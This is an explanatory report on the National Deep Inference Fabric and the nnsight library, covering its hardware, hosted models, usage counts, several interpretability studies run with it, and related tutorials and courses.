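# The National Deep Inference Fabric: its users, its teaching and the research done with it

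## What NDIF offers and how widely it is used

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared computing service for research on the internals of large AI models. It runs open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download, subject to a licence) on its own machines and lets researchers elsewhere read and change the calculations inside them. A team under the computer scientist David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston runs the service, and NCSA, the supercomputing centre of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, supplies the hardware. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it, and NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* puts the award at $9 million. Researchers write their experiments in nnsight, a free Python library from the same team. Because nnsight also works without NDIF, on a laptop or a university cluster,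 the number of nnsight users is a poor measure of how many people use NDIF.

### Activations and interventions

Most users of both work in interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them, and predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The numbers at any step are called activations. In an example on *nnsight*'s page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the small model GPT-2 splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens. A researcher who saves the output of one layer gets 768 numbers for each token.

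Reading activations can show that a model contains some piece of information, but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing how the output changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives an example using the prompt "The truth is the" and Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers set the values of three neurons in layer 16 (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the prompt's last token, and the model continued with "lie" rather than "truth". The prompt and the rest of the model stayed the same, so changing those three values was enough to reverse the meaning of the answer, though one prompt cannot establish that the change would have the same effect on others.

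A common variant, activation patching, takes the new value from a second run of the model instead of choosing it by hand. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the prompts "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". They copy the activation at the last token of "The Colosseum" over the activation at the last token of "The Louvre", both at layer 5. The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris", so the activation at the landmark's name already carries, at that early layer, the information later layers use to determine the city.

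In PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, the three-neuron experiment takes six lines of code, which attach a custom function to the layer, run the model and detach the function again. In nnsight it takes three. The first opens a block and names the prompt, the second sets the neurons to 10, and the third saves the output:

```
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
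    out = lm.output.save()
```

When a researcher sets the flag `remote=True`, nnsight sends the block to NDIF, which runs the intervention on its own copy of the model and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. Otherwise, the same code runs on the researcher's computer. A group can therefore develop a method locally on a small model, then move it to a very large one by changing the model's name and adding the flag. PyPI still documents this flag, though the library has changed a good deal since the paper. The examples for version 0.8.4 (November 2026) load a model with `TransformersModel`, where the paper uses `LanguageModel`.

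### Why the largest models need shared machines

A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one good graphics processor (GPU), but Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, does not. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters alone fill about 810 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's H100, a common GPU in research clusters, holds 80 gigabytes. A group would need at least eleven of them, which is more than the eight in a typical server, so it would have to split the model across machines and adapt its experimental code to the split. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for laboratories with access to such hardware at about 70 billion parameters. NDIF goes further and calls the necessary resources "not practical at institutional scale". NDIF has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the memory requirements support it for most university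 groups.

NDIF loads each model once and lets many people use the same copy. A conventional supercomputing centre allots whole machines to one researcher, who must first load the model. On NDIF, according to its *The Fabric* page, a task may occupy a shared model for only a fraction of a second. Each intervention applies to a single run and leaves the stored parameters unchanged, so users do not interfere with one another's work. They do have to wait their turn, because the version in the 2024 paper handled requests in a queue. When the team simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed activation patching for a single user, both on a cluster machine with four H100s and through NDIF. They used OPT, an older family of Meta models that comes in many sizes, and found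 that NDIF saved time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

| OPT model (parameters) | Loading, own cluster | Loading, NDIF | One run, own cluster | One run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 s | 0.36 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 billion | 5.97 s | 0.37 s | 0.43 s | 0.77 s |
| 66 billion | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |

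NDIF saves time only in loading the model. The experiment ran more slowly on NDIF at every model size, because requests and results have to travel over the network. With the 66-billion-parameter model, an NDIF user saves about 23 seconds at the start and then loses 0.85 seconds on each run, so a laboratory that keeps the model in its own memory would catch up by the 28th run. Speed is therefore a modest advantage for people who already have the hardware, while NDIF lets people without it run experiments they otherwise could not.

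The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a peer-to-peer system in which different computers each host some of a model's layers. The two performed about equally on ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals has to send the intermediate values to the user's computer and back for each change.

### The survey behind the case for NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure whether the cost of hardware had confined researchers to small models. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed everything from before 2019 and any papers without experiments on models, such as surveys and tutorials. They also removed papers that examined only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models (the transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models), which left 184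 studies. For each study, they noted the largest model it examined and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects that was then a standard measure of general ability.

Of the studies published since February 2023, 60.6% examined only models that score below 40% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%. Much better open-weight models were available. In 2019–2020 the median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

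These numbers have limitations. The reference list of a single survey reflects what its authors thought worth citing, and for a few models without an MMLU score, most of them older, the team estimated one from models of similar size. The gap also has more than one possible cause. A small model is easier to study exhaustively, and some researchers would presumably choose one even if large models were free to use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that engineering and infrastructure barriers "may" be part of the explanation. Most importantly, the survey covers 2019 to 2024 and ends when access to Llama 3.1 405B through NDIF was still a pilot, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the service but does not show what the service has achieved since.

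### The hosted models

In June 2026, NDIF's home page featured four hosted models, each marked "hot" or "warm". Engineers usually call a model hot when it is loaded and ready, and warm when it needs some preparation first. The beta version of NDIF's website features a different selection, which includes an image generator. Neither selection is complete, and NDIF's *Get Started* page directs users to a live status page for the full list.

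| Model | Developer | Release | Where NDIF features it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Meta | July 2024 | Home page (hot) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | Home page (warm), beta site |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Home page (warm) |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI | August 2025 | Beta site |
| GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | June 2021 | Beta site |
| FLUX.1-Schnell (images) | Black Forest Labs | August 2024 | Beta site |

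NDIF's hardware is small for a national facility. It has one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in total. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the large machine has about 1,130. Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format takes up most of that, so it could not share the machine with DeepSeek R1. This is probably why neither model was always ready to use.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and other providers have moved on to them. In May 2026 the National Research Platform, another computing network for academic users, listed Kimi (1 trillion parameters), GLM-5 (744 billion) and a Qwen model (397 billion) on its *Available Models* page. That autumn the commercial host DeepInfra listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro on its *Current status* page. DeepSeek had by then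 released V4.1, but R1 was still the newest model on NDIF's home page. NDIF was intended to remove the lag that the 2024 survey found among researchers, but to some extent its own models now lag too.

However, a newer model on another service does not replace what NDIF provides. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview*, for example, describes access to gpt-oss-120b through a chat window and a conventional programming interface, neither of which is designed for changing activations. NDIF may also be able to run more than the models it features. In September 2025 it announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, and its home page now advertises deployment on demand. Memory still limits the size of these models. A trillion parameters in 16-bit format take up about 2,000 gigabytes, so a model like Kimi would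 fit on NDIF's largest machine only in compressed form.

### Counting the users

Anyone in the world may use nnsight on their own hardware, but NDIF reserves the NSF-funded machines for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Most public usage figures do not separate these two groups.

The figures covering the longest period are for the library, nnsight, on GitHub, where the team publishes its code and users can "star" a project, much like bookmarking it. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms recorded 388 stars for nnsight on 25 October 2024. NDIF's GitHub page showed 891 on 10 April 2026, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* page, which dates from late May 2026 or after, shows 951. The count therefore more than doubled in about a year and a half. The software that runs the NDIF server had only 44 stars in April 2026, but this is a poor guide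 to the service's popularity, because nobody needs the server's code to send it an experiment. NDIF also reported more than 1,200 members on its Discord chat server in June 2026 and, on the undated beta site, "100+" universities and laboratories. It does not specify whether an institution is counted because of a registered account, an author's affiliation on a paper or some other connection.

The publication figures differ by a factor of thirty. NDIF lists 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF". It asks authors on the same page to email the team about their work, so the list may consist largely of studies whose authors got in touch or whom the team already knew. The June 2026 home page gives a figure of "110+" published papers by researchers worldwide who use "NDIF and NNsight". Given the US condition on remote access, that total very likely includes studies whose authors ran the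 library on their own machines. The beta site's "1000+" counts research citations. It could refer to works that cite the 2024 paper or to citations of all the studies that used either tool. Either count would include work by people who never ran nnsight.

The three totals don't show how many studies used NDIF's machines, because NDIF asks users of the library and users of the service to cite the same paper. Its citation-tracking software also covers both; NDIF describes it as a tool for cataloguing papers "citing or using" either one. Counts of active accounts or completed remote jobs would measure use of the service far better than citations do. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 review by NDIF's funder, NSF, covers the national programme that provides AI resources to researchers. It reports that the programme as a whole has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but it gives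 no usage figure for NDIF and still describes the service's work for US researchers in the future tense. For now, the only way to tell whether a given study ran on NDIF is to read how it describes its methods.

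## Studies run on hosted models or with the library

Two papers from 2025 report experiments on NDIF's machines. One examines how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe, and the other what a model's later layers contribute. A third paper from that year used nnsight but reports no work on NDIF. A fourth, on an image generator, appears to have used neither, although NDIF has promoted it. A study that used NDIF needed it only if the main result depended on a model too large for any other hardware the researchers could get.

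### How Llama models track characters' beliefs

People who read a story can usually separate what is true in it from what each character knows, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Language models pass some tests of this ability and fail others, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed a general procedure or relied on superficial patterns in the text. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for a procedure inside the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

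They wrote templates for simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. If asked about Bob's belief, it should answer "unknown", because neither character saw what the other did.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model reaches "coffee" in five steps:

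1. As it processes the story, the model attaches a marker to each character, container and drink that records its place in the order. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", next to that drink's own marker.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the last token of the prompt, where it has to produce the answer.
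4. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, matches these markers with the copies at "coffee" and brings back the marker "second drink".
5. Attention then matches "second drink" with the drink that carries this marker and brings back the word "coffee".

The team calls each of the two matching steps a lookback. It is like following a pointer in a computer program, a stored address that leads to a piece of data. The model processes text in order and reaches the coffee before the question, so labelling the drink for later use takes less work than working out every possible answer.

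To test the proposal, the researchers used activation patching with pairs of stories. In the second story of one pair, Carla and her cup come first and both drinks are new, so the correct answer is "tea". They copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the run with the original story. When they copied it after layer 56 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by that point the activation contains the word itself.

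Between layers 34 and 52, the same operation produced "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The proposed mechanism predicts exactly this. At these layers the last token carries only the marker "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because a model that simply carried the answer forward would have said "tea". Further experiments located the earlier steps:

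| Activations copied from the other story | Layers | Answer changes from "coffee" to |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | After 56 | "tea" |
| Last token of the prompt | 34–52 | "beer" |
| The two drinks, from a story with the same sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "beer" |
| The characters and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | 20–34 | "beer" |

Some stories also include a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla, so he should now know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of another lookback that connects this sentence with the text after it. Copying the activations of the sentence alone changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the later tokens alone changed it after layer 31. In between, only copying both changed the answer, as expected if the model has to match two copies of a marker. Because the stories had only two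 characters, however, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

The stories are short and follow a fixed pattern, and the team analysed only those that the model answered correctly. The results therefore explain how the model succeeds on simple cases, but offer little evidence about why models fail on harder ones. However, the researchers also found the mechanism in BigToM, a set of stories they had not written.

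Only the work on Llama-3.1-405B ran on NDIF. The team ran the other two models on two A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. All the layer numbers above come from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the central finding did not depend on NDIF. The service let the researchers check a much larger model, which would not have fit on those two GPUs. Even in the compressed 8-bit format they used, its parameters take up about 405 gigabytes.

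Researchers can also rent the hardware. In 2026 an independent researcher rented a server with eight H100s for the LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. The researcher inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. An earlier study had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met strict criteria for detection in about 20% of trials, but Llama met them in none of 400. The budget allowed tests of only two concepts, on a model compressed to 8 bits, and the researcher could not rule out that compression caused the negative result. NDIF would have removed the rental cost but perhaps not the compression, since Prakash and colleagues also used an 8-bit model.

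### What the later layers contribute

Larger language models usually have more layers. The extra layers could let a model solve harder problems, with early layers working out one step of a calculation and later layers using the result for the next. They could also just do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to find out which of these current models do. All three researchers work at Stanford University and are not part of the NDIF team.

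For each token, a transformer keeps a running total, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer's contribution is the total after the layer minus the total before it. The researchers measured these contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions.

They first compared the size of each contribution with the size of the running total. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal because the total grows as layers add to it, but the contributions also changed direction at the same point. Contributions in much of the first half partly cancelled the running total, while those in the second half mainly reinforced it.

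A small contribution could still be important to later layers, so the team also skipped layers one at a time. If *d* is a later layer's contribution in the normal run and *d′* is its contribution when an earlier layer is missing, the effect of the missing layer is

‖*d′* − *d*‖ / ‖*d*‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that the later layer does exactly the same thing with or without the earlier one. Skipping layers in the first half changed much of what followed. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them, though it changed the model's prediction of the next token about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the output, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

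The researchers also skipped a layer only for the earlier part of the text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping nearly any layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference. If those layers were producing intermediate results that the model needed later, skipping them should have disrupted the later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. The provisional predictions they read from each layer also began to converge on the final prediction at about the model's midpoint.

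Harder problems did not make the model use more of its depth either. The average position of the influential layers, calculated from 20 examples at each difficulty level, stayed about the same for harder maths problems and for questions that required more steps of reasoning. The researchers also trained linear formulas to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of one with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one.

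The evidence is consistent across several methods, but each has weaknesses. Ten problems are a small sample, and the results were less clear for two-step factual questions than for arithmetic. The finding also applies only to the computation behind a single token. Csordás and colleagues recognise that a model can get around the limit by writing out an intermediate result and processing it again from the first layer. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) later found the same underuse of layers in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and called for better-validated measures of depth.

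Csordás and colleagues state that they used NDIF and nnsight for most of the experiments in the main paper, and thank NDIF's engineers for help with the infrastructure. The paper is therefore the clearest case of outside researchers using the service for their central results. NDIF also chose this paper for its first replication tutorial. The researchers chose Qwen for the comparison between models because GPU memory was limited, which suggests that they trained the formulas for that comparison on their own hardware.

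They probably could have done the rest without NDIF too. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit format, and Prakash and colleagues ran a model of the same size on two GPUs. The later Qwen results show the effect even in a model that fits on an ordinary graphics card. Still, a claim about why adding layers brings diminishing returns is more convincing when the evidence comes from a model with many layers, and NDIF made such a model easy to use.

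### Two ways of copying text

nnsight's role is separate from NDIF's in Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They studied attention heads, the many small units within each layer's attention that move information between tokens. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which help a model repeat a passage. When a token appears for the second time, such a head finds the first occurrence and copies the token that came after it. This works well for exact repetition but not for translation, where a word and its equivalent may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues asked whether other heads copy whole words.

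They searched for them with activation patching. Suppose a prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then repeats the random string and the "w". The researchers took the output of one head just before the second "w" and copied it into a prompt without the earlier "waxwing". They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the token *after* the next one:

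concept score = average of [P(second token, with the head's output copied in) − P(second token, without it)]

A head that copies one token at a time should help with "w" but not "ax", while one that carries the whole word should help with both. The team averaged the score over 1,024 names and phrases, and ran a similar test with random tokens for heads that copy token by token.

The researchers applied both tests to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The highest-scoring heads on the two tests were mostly different. Word-copying heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, were concentrated in the early-middle layers and tended to draw information from the last token of a word.

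The researchers then disabled the two groups in turn, replacing each head's output with its average value on unrelated text. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words and supply synonyms. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words with either group disabled, because it can use the other group to copy them. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8B did something similar with code, rewriting a short loop as an equivalent single line.

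To test more directly whether the concept heads carry meaning, the team copied the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation of another word. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had transferred the meaning without the language. Copying the outputs of a different group of heads, which earlier work had linked to recognising the task, changed the output language but kept the meaning.

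The heads do not divide cleanly into two groups, since some scored well on both kinds of copying. Disabling token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia, and the separation was also weaker for single-token words. The study tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so its findings may not hold for much larger models.

Feucht and colleagues wrote their experiments in nnsight and thank the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, for some of the computing power. They mention no work on NDIF, and they would not have needed it for models of this size. nnsight was also convenient rather than necessary. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes using PyTorch's own tools for activation patching in every layer of models of four sizes. The paper rules out nnsight on the grounds that the simpler approach works with any model of the same general design without rewriting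 the model's code.

### Editing an image generator from the inside

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a model that generates pictures from text. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to represent each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers can often recognise what a pattern stands for, such as an object or a visual style, and can add or remove it while the model generates the picture.

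The team collected activations from 1.5 million prompts and trained autoencoders to find patterns in the four parts of SDXL Turbo that most affected the image. To test the patterns, they transferred some of them from one image to another during generation, for example from a pig to a bunny, and checked whether the second image gained the intended feature without changing too much else. In eight of nine types of edit, the patterns worked better than individual neurons or a simpler method of transferring activations. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. One part of the model had the most influence on objects and details, and another on colour, background and style.

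NDIF published a talk on this work on its YouTube channel, but Surkov and colleagues do not appear to have used NDIF for it. They wrote their own library, SDLens, to read and change the model's activations, and they thank the staff who run the computing clusters at EPFL, the Swiss university where most of them work. Their paper does not cite the NDIF paper. SDXL Turbo is also small enough that they did not need NDIF's shared machines.

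### Authors inside and outside the NDIF team

A simple test of independence is to compare each paper's authors with Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the 20 people who introduced NDIF in 2024.

| Study | Work on NDIF | Authors | Also authors of the 2024 NDIF paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 405B model only | 8 | 3 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Most main experiments | 3 | 0 |
| Feucht and colleagues | None stated | 4 | 3 |
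| Surkov and colleagues | None stated | 8 | 1 |

David Bau, who leads NDIF, co-wrote every paper except the one from Stanford, in which Csordás and colleagues thank him for his comments. The test also misses other connections. Feucht, for example, did not work on the 2024 paper but is at the same university as the NDIF team. Four papers are too few to estimate the share of outsiders among all users, but they show that a paper can be connected to the project as much through its authors as through its use of the machines.

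In *NDIF*, a 2026 poster abstract for neuroscientists, the team credits "research using NDIF" with insights into theory of mind, multilingual concepts and the way models process sentences, but does not name the studies. If the team means Prakash and colleagues' work on theory of mind, the claim is correct, but most of the detailed evidence came from those researchers' own two GPUs. If it means Feucht and colleagues' work on multilingual concepts, it credits the service with research for which they acknowledge only the library.

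## Tutorials, courses, forums and workshops

A newcomer needs only nnsight and a free key, which identifies the user to the service, to run a first experiment on NDIF. The command `pip install nnsight` installs the library, and NDIF issues the key to people who register on its website. It also provides a beginner's notebook in Google Colab, a site that runs Python in a web browser. In the syntax that PyPI documents for version 0.8.4, a first remote experiment looks like this:

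```
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel
CONFIG.set_default_api_key("paste-your-key-here")
prompt = "The Louvre is in the city of"
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    hidden = llama.model.layers[16].output.save()
```

While the user waits, nnsight shows whether the job is queued, running or complete. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) dates this display to January 2026. When the job is complete, the variable `hidden` holds 4,096 numbers for each token of the prompt.

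Nobody can read those numbers directly, so lessons often teach the logit lens next. This technique takes the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a prediction and applies it to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. The comment in PyPI's example describes a middle layer, but the code mistakenly uses the last one and so returns the model's ordinary prediction. Learners have to change the layer number to see how a prediction develops across layers.

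Learners may not need to write the code themselves, but they still have to decide which experiment would answer their question. NDIF publishes add-ons that teach the coding agents Claude Code and Codex how to use nnsight, and in January 2026 it added a guide of about 1,800 lines for such agents.

### Antonyms with GPT-J: the ARENA exercises

ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, has a longer lesson that teaches nnsight alongside a research method. Callum McDougall based the lesson on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, in which David Bau and colleagues studied how models pick up a task from examples. For instance, a model given the prompt "top:bottom, tall:short, accept:" has to infer that it should answer with an opposite. The researchers extracted a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a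 different prompt can make the model perform the same task.

Students work with GPT-J-6B and start with a simpler version of this idea. They run a set of antonym prompts, save one layer's output at the last token of each and take the average. Then they add the average at the same layer while the model processes a word without any examples. Simplified, and in the older syntax that some lessons still use, the code is:

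```
with model.trace(antonym_prompts):
    h = model.transformer.h[12].output[0][:, -1].mean(dim=0).save()

with model.trace("old:"):
    model.transformer.h[12].output[0][:, -1] += h
    answer = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
```

If the average encodes the task, the model should answer "young". In the original research, adding the average at layer 12 made GPT-J give the antonym in 24.3% of cases. That is far from reliable, but a word on its own doesn't indicate that the task is to give its opposite.

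Students next combine the two steps into a single run. nnsight can process several prompts at once while keeping the code for each separate, so the average from the antonym prompts can go straight into the run on the other prompt. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall recalls discovering this partway through and drawing a diagram to make sense of it, which he then included in the lesson. The exercises then turn to function vectors, which are the sum of the average outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for the task. They work better than the average of a whole layer. They also work in ordinary sentences, and the researchers used them to make GPT-J translate English into French and name the capitals of countries.

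McDougall started from NDIF's demonstration notebook, did most of the replication in one weekend and wrote hints for the parts that had caused trouble. According to the study-group guide *Week 11 / 12*, GPT-J takes up about 12 gigabytes, so students can run it on their own GPU or on NDIF. All students therefore learn nnsight in the lesson, but only those without a suitable GPU need NDIF. ARENA has since gained eight more exercise sets, according to *New ARENA material*, and not all of them centre on nnsight. For example, the one on attribution graphs uses the circuit-tracer library.

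### Shorter tutorials and recorded talks

Most of NDIF's own tutorials are based on published papers. In July 2025 it released a notebook that reproduces the main figures of Csordás and colleagues' study of model depth. Later that month it announced a series of "mini paper" tutorials, in which researchers try out the methods and results of recent work.

NDIF's first tutorial on something other than a language model came out in May 2025. It teaches Diffusion Lens, a technique for studying image generators. The learner produces a picture from each intermediate layer of the text encoder, the part of the generator that processes the prompt, to see how the representation of the text develops.

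NDIF also keeps a "cookbook" on GitHub, which it says contains implementations of most papers in the field. The cookbook had six stars in April 2026, which suggests that few people have found it.

The recorded talks began in August 2025 on NDIF's YouTube channel. Bau gave the first, on ROME, a method for locating and editing facts stored in a language model. The organisers then promised new talks every week, and early speakers included Jack Merullo and Roy Rinberg. The series covers interpretability research in general, and at least one talk, on SDXL Turbo, has no connection with NDIF's tools.

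### How updates break old lessons

nnsight has changed enough since 2024 that a learner can follow an old lesson exactly and still get an error. Up to version 0.4, which NDIF released in February 2025, the code inside a trace did not handle real activations. The user worked with placeholders, called proxies, while nnsight recorded the operations as a graph and carried them out when the model ran. Version 0.5, available as a prerelease from June 2025, removed the proxies. The user's code now runs alongside the model and receives the actual numbers, so it can include any Python and is easier to debug. It also has to request layers in the order in which the model reaches them, and in January 2026 NDIF added a warning about this to nnsight's introductory page.

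Later versions changed more of the basic commands. In April 2026, NDIF's *Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the home page of the nnsight website, still showed the older forms of the first two commands below.

| Operation | Older form | Form in version 0.8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Load a language model | `LanguageModel` | `TransformersModel` |
| Read a layer of GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[6].output[0]` | `model.transformer.h[6].output` |
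| Collect generated text | `model.generator.output` | `tracer.result` |

The missing `[0]` can do the most damage, because old code may keep running and give wrong results. The change comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which nnsight uses to load models. Model layers used to return several items together, and `[0]` picked out the activations. From version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers returned only the activations. Dumas (2025) writes in *nnterp* that this caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments.

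In the antonym code above, for example, if a layer returns only activations, `[0]` selects the first prompt, and `[:, -1]` then selects the last number of every token instead of all the numbers of the last token. Python reports no error, so the student may conclude that the method doesn't work.

Dumas's library, nnterp, guards against such mistakes. It runs on top of nnsight and gives the corresponding parts of more than 50 models the same names. GPT-2's layers are normally at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's at `model.model.layers`, but with nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` returns the activations from the same position in both.

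Whenever someone loads a model, nnterp also tests whether the activations have the expected shape and whether an intervention changes the output. Dumas reports that these tests caught the Hugging Face change on the first day, but cautions that they are basic and can miss subtler errors. An older library, TransformerLens, also has uniform names, but it rewrites each model in its own code, so its results can differ slightly from the original's. In November 2025, remote execution was only planned for nnterp. NDIF now presents nnterp as one of its own projects, and its *Documentation* includes a `remote` setting.

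### Exploring models without code

Workbench is a web interface that lets users apply interpretability techniques to open-weight models from their browser without writing code. It runs on nnsight and NDIF. NDIF opened it as a public beta in October 2025, inviting people to explore the inside of a 405-billion-parameter model. The team's 2026 poster abstract describes it as a tool for quick exploration and teaching.

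There is little sign so far of courses that use the National Deep Inference Fabric. An obvious candidate is the course that Bau's laboratory taught in spring 2026, but its syllabus (Northeastern University, 2026) instead lists Colab notebooks and, for early exploration, the logit lens or the website Neuronpedia. Each team had a PhD student from outside computer science, several computing students and a mentor from the laboratory. The teams had about 15 weeks to write a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from the PhD student's field, and they reached activation patching and function vectors about a third of the way through.

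Users seem to want tools like Workbench. Pilot users of a European counterpart to NDIF, described in *eDIF* (2025), rated the relevance of features that need little or no code at 4 out of 5 on average, though some worried that hiding the complexity would make results harder to reproduce and interpret.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a separate browser tool that displays a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word decoded there with the logit lens. To patch an activation, the learner drags a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer in another's. In the paper's example, dragging a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes Llama-3.1-70B's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A third grid shows which later cells changed. The models run on NDIF, so learners can also do this with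 the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

### What learners gain

PatchLens has also produced the best evidence on what people learn from NDIF-based teaching. This evidence comes partly from the NDIF team, since two of the five researchers, Adam Belfki and Jonathan Bell, also worked on the 2024 NDIF paper.

In an initial workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used a notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B on NDIF. Ten finished, and nine of those found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

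The students had more trouble designing an experiment to test whether such a result was general. Most said they understood text generation better afterwards, but some became less confident that they could explain it. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this drop in confidence as more realistic self-assessment, since these students were also making competent observations.

The team then ran a randomised study with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. It assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that uses the much smaller GPT-2 to teach how language models work. Both groups then took the same 13-question test.

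| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score (out of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental effort (0–10) | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 points lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 higher. The study was too small to tell whether Transformer Explainer taught more, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. PatchLens users also tended to overestimate what they had learned, rating their understanding above their test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine in the other group.

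Participants took the test only after using the tools, so it did not measure how much anyone improved. Its questions were limited to topics that either tool could prepare people for, such as what is available to a model in its context window, so it did not measure what people learned about activation patching from PatchLens. The large difference in prompts partly reflects the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial encourages people to try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already loaded.

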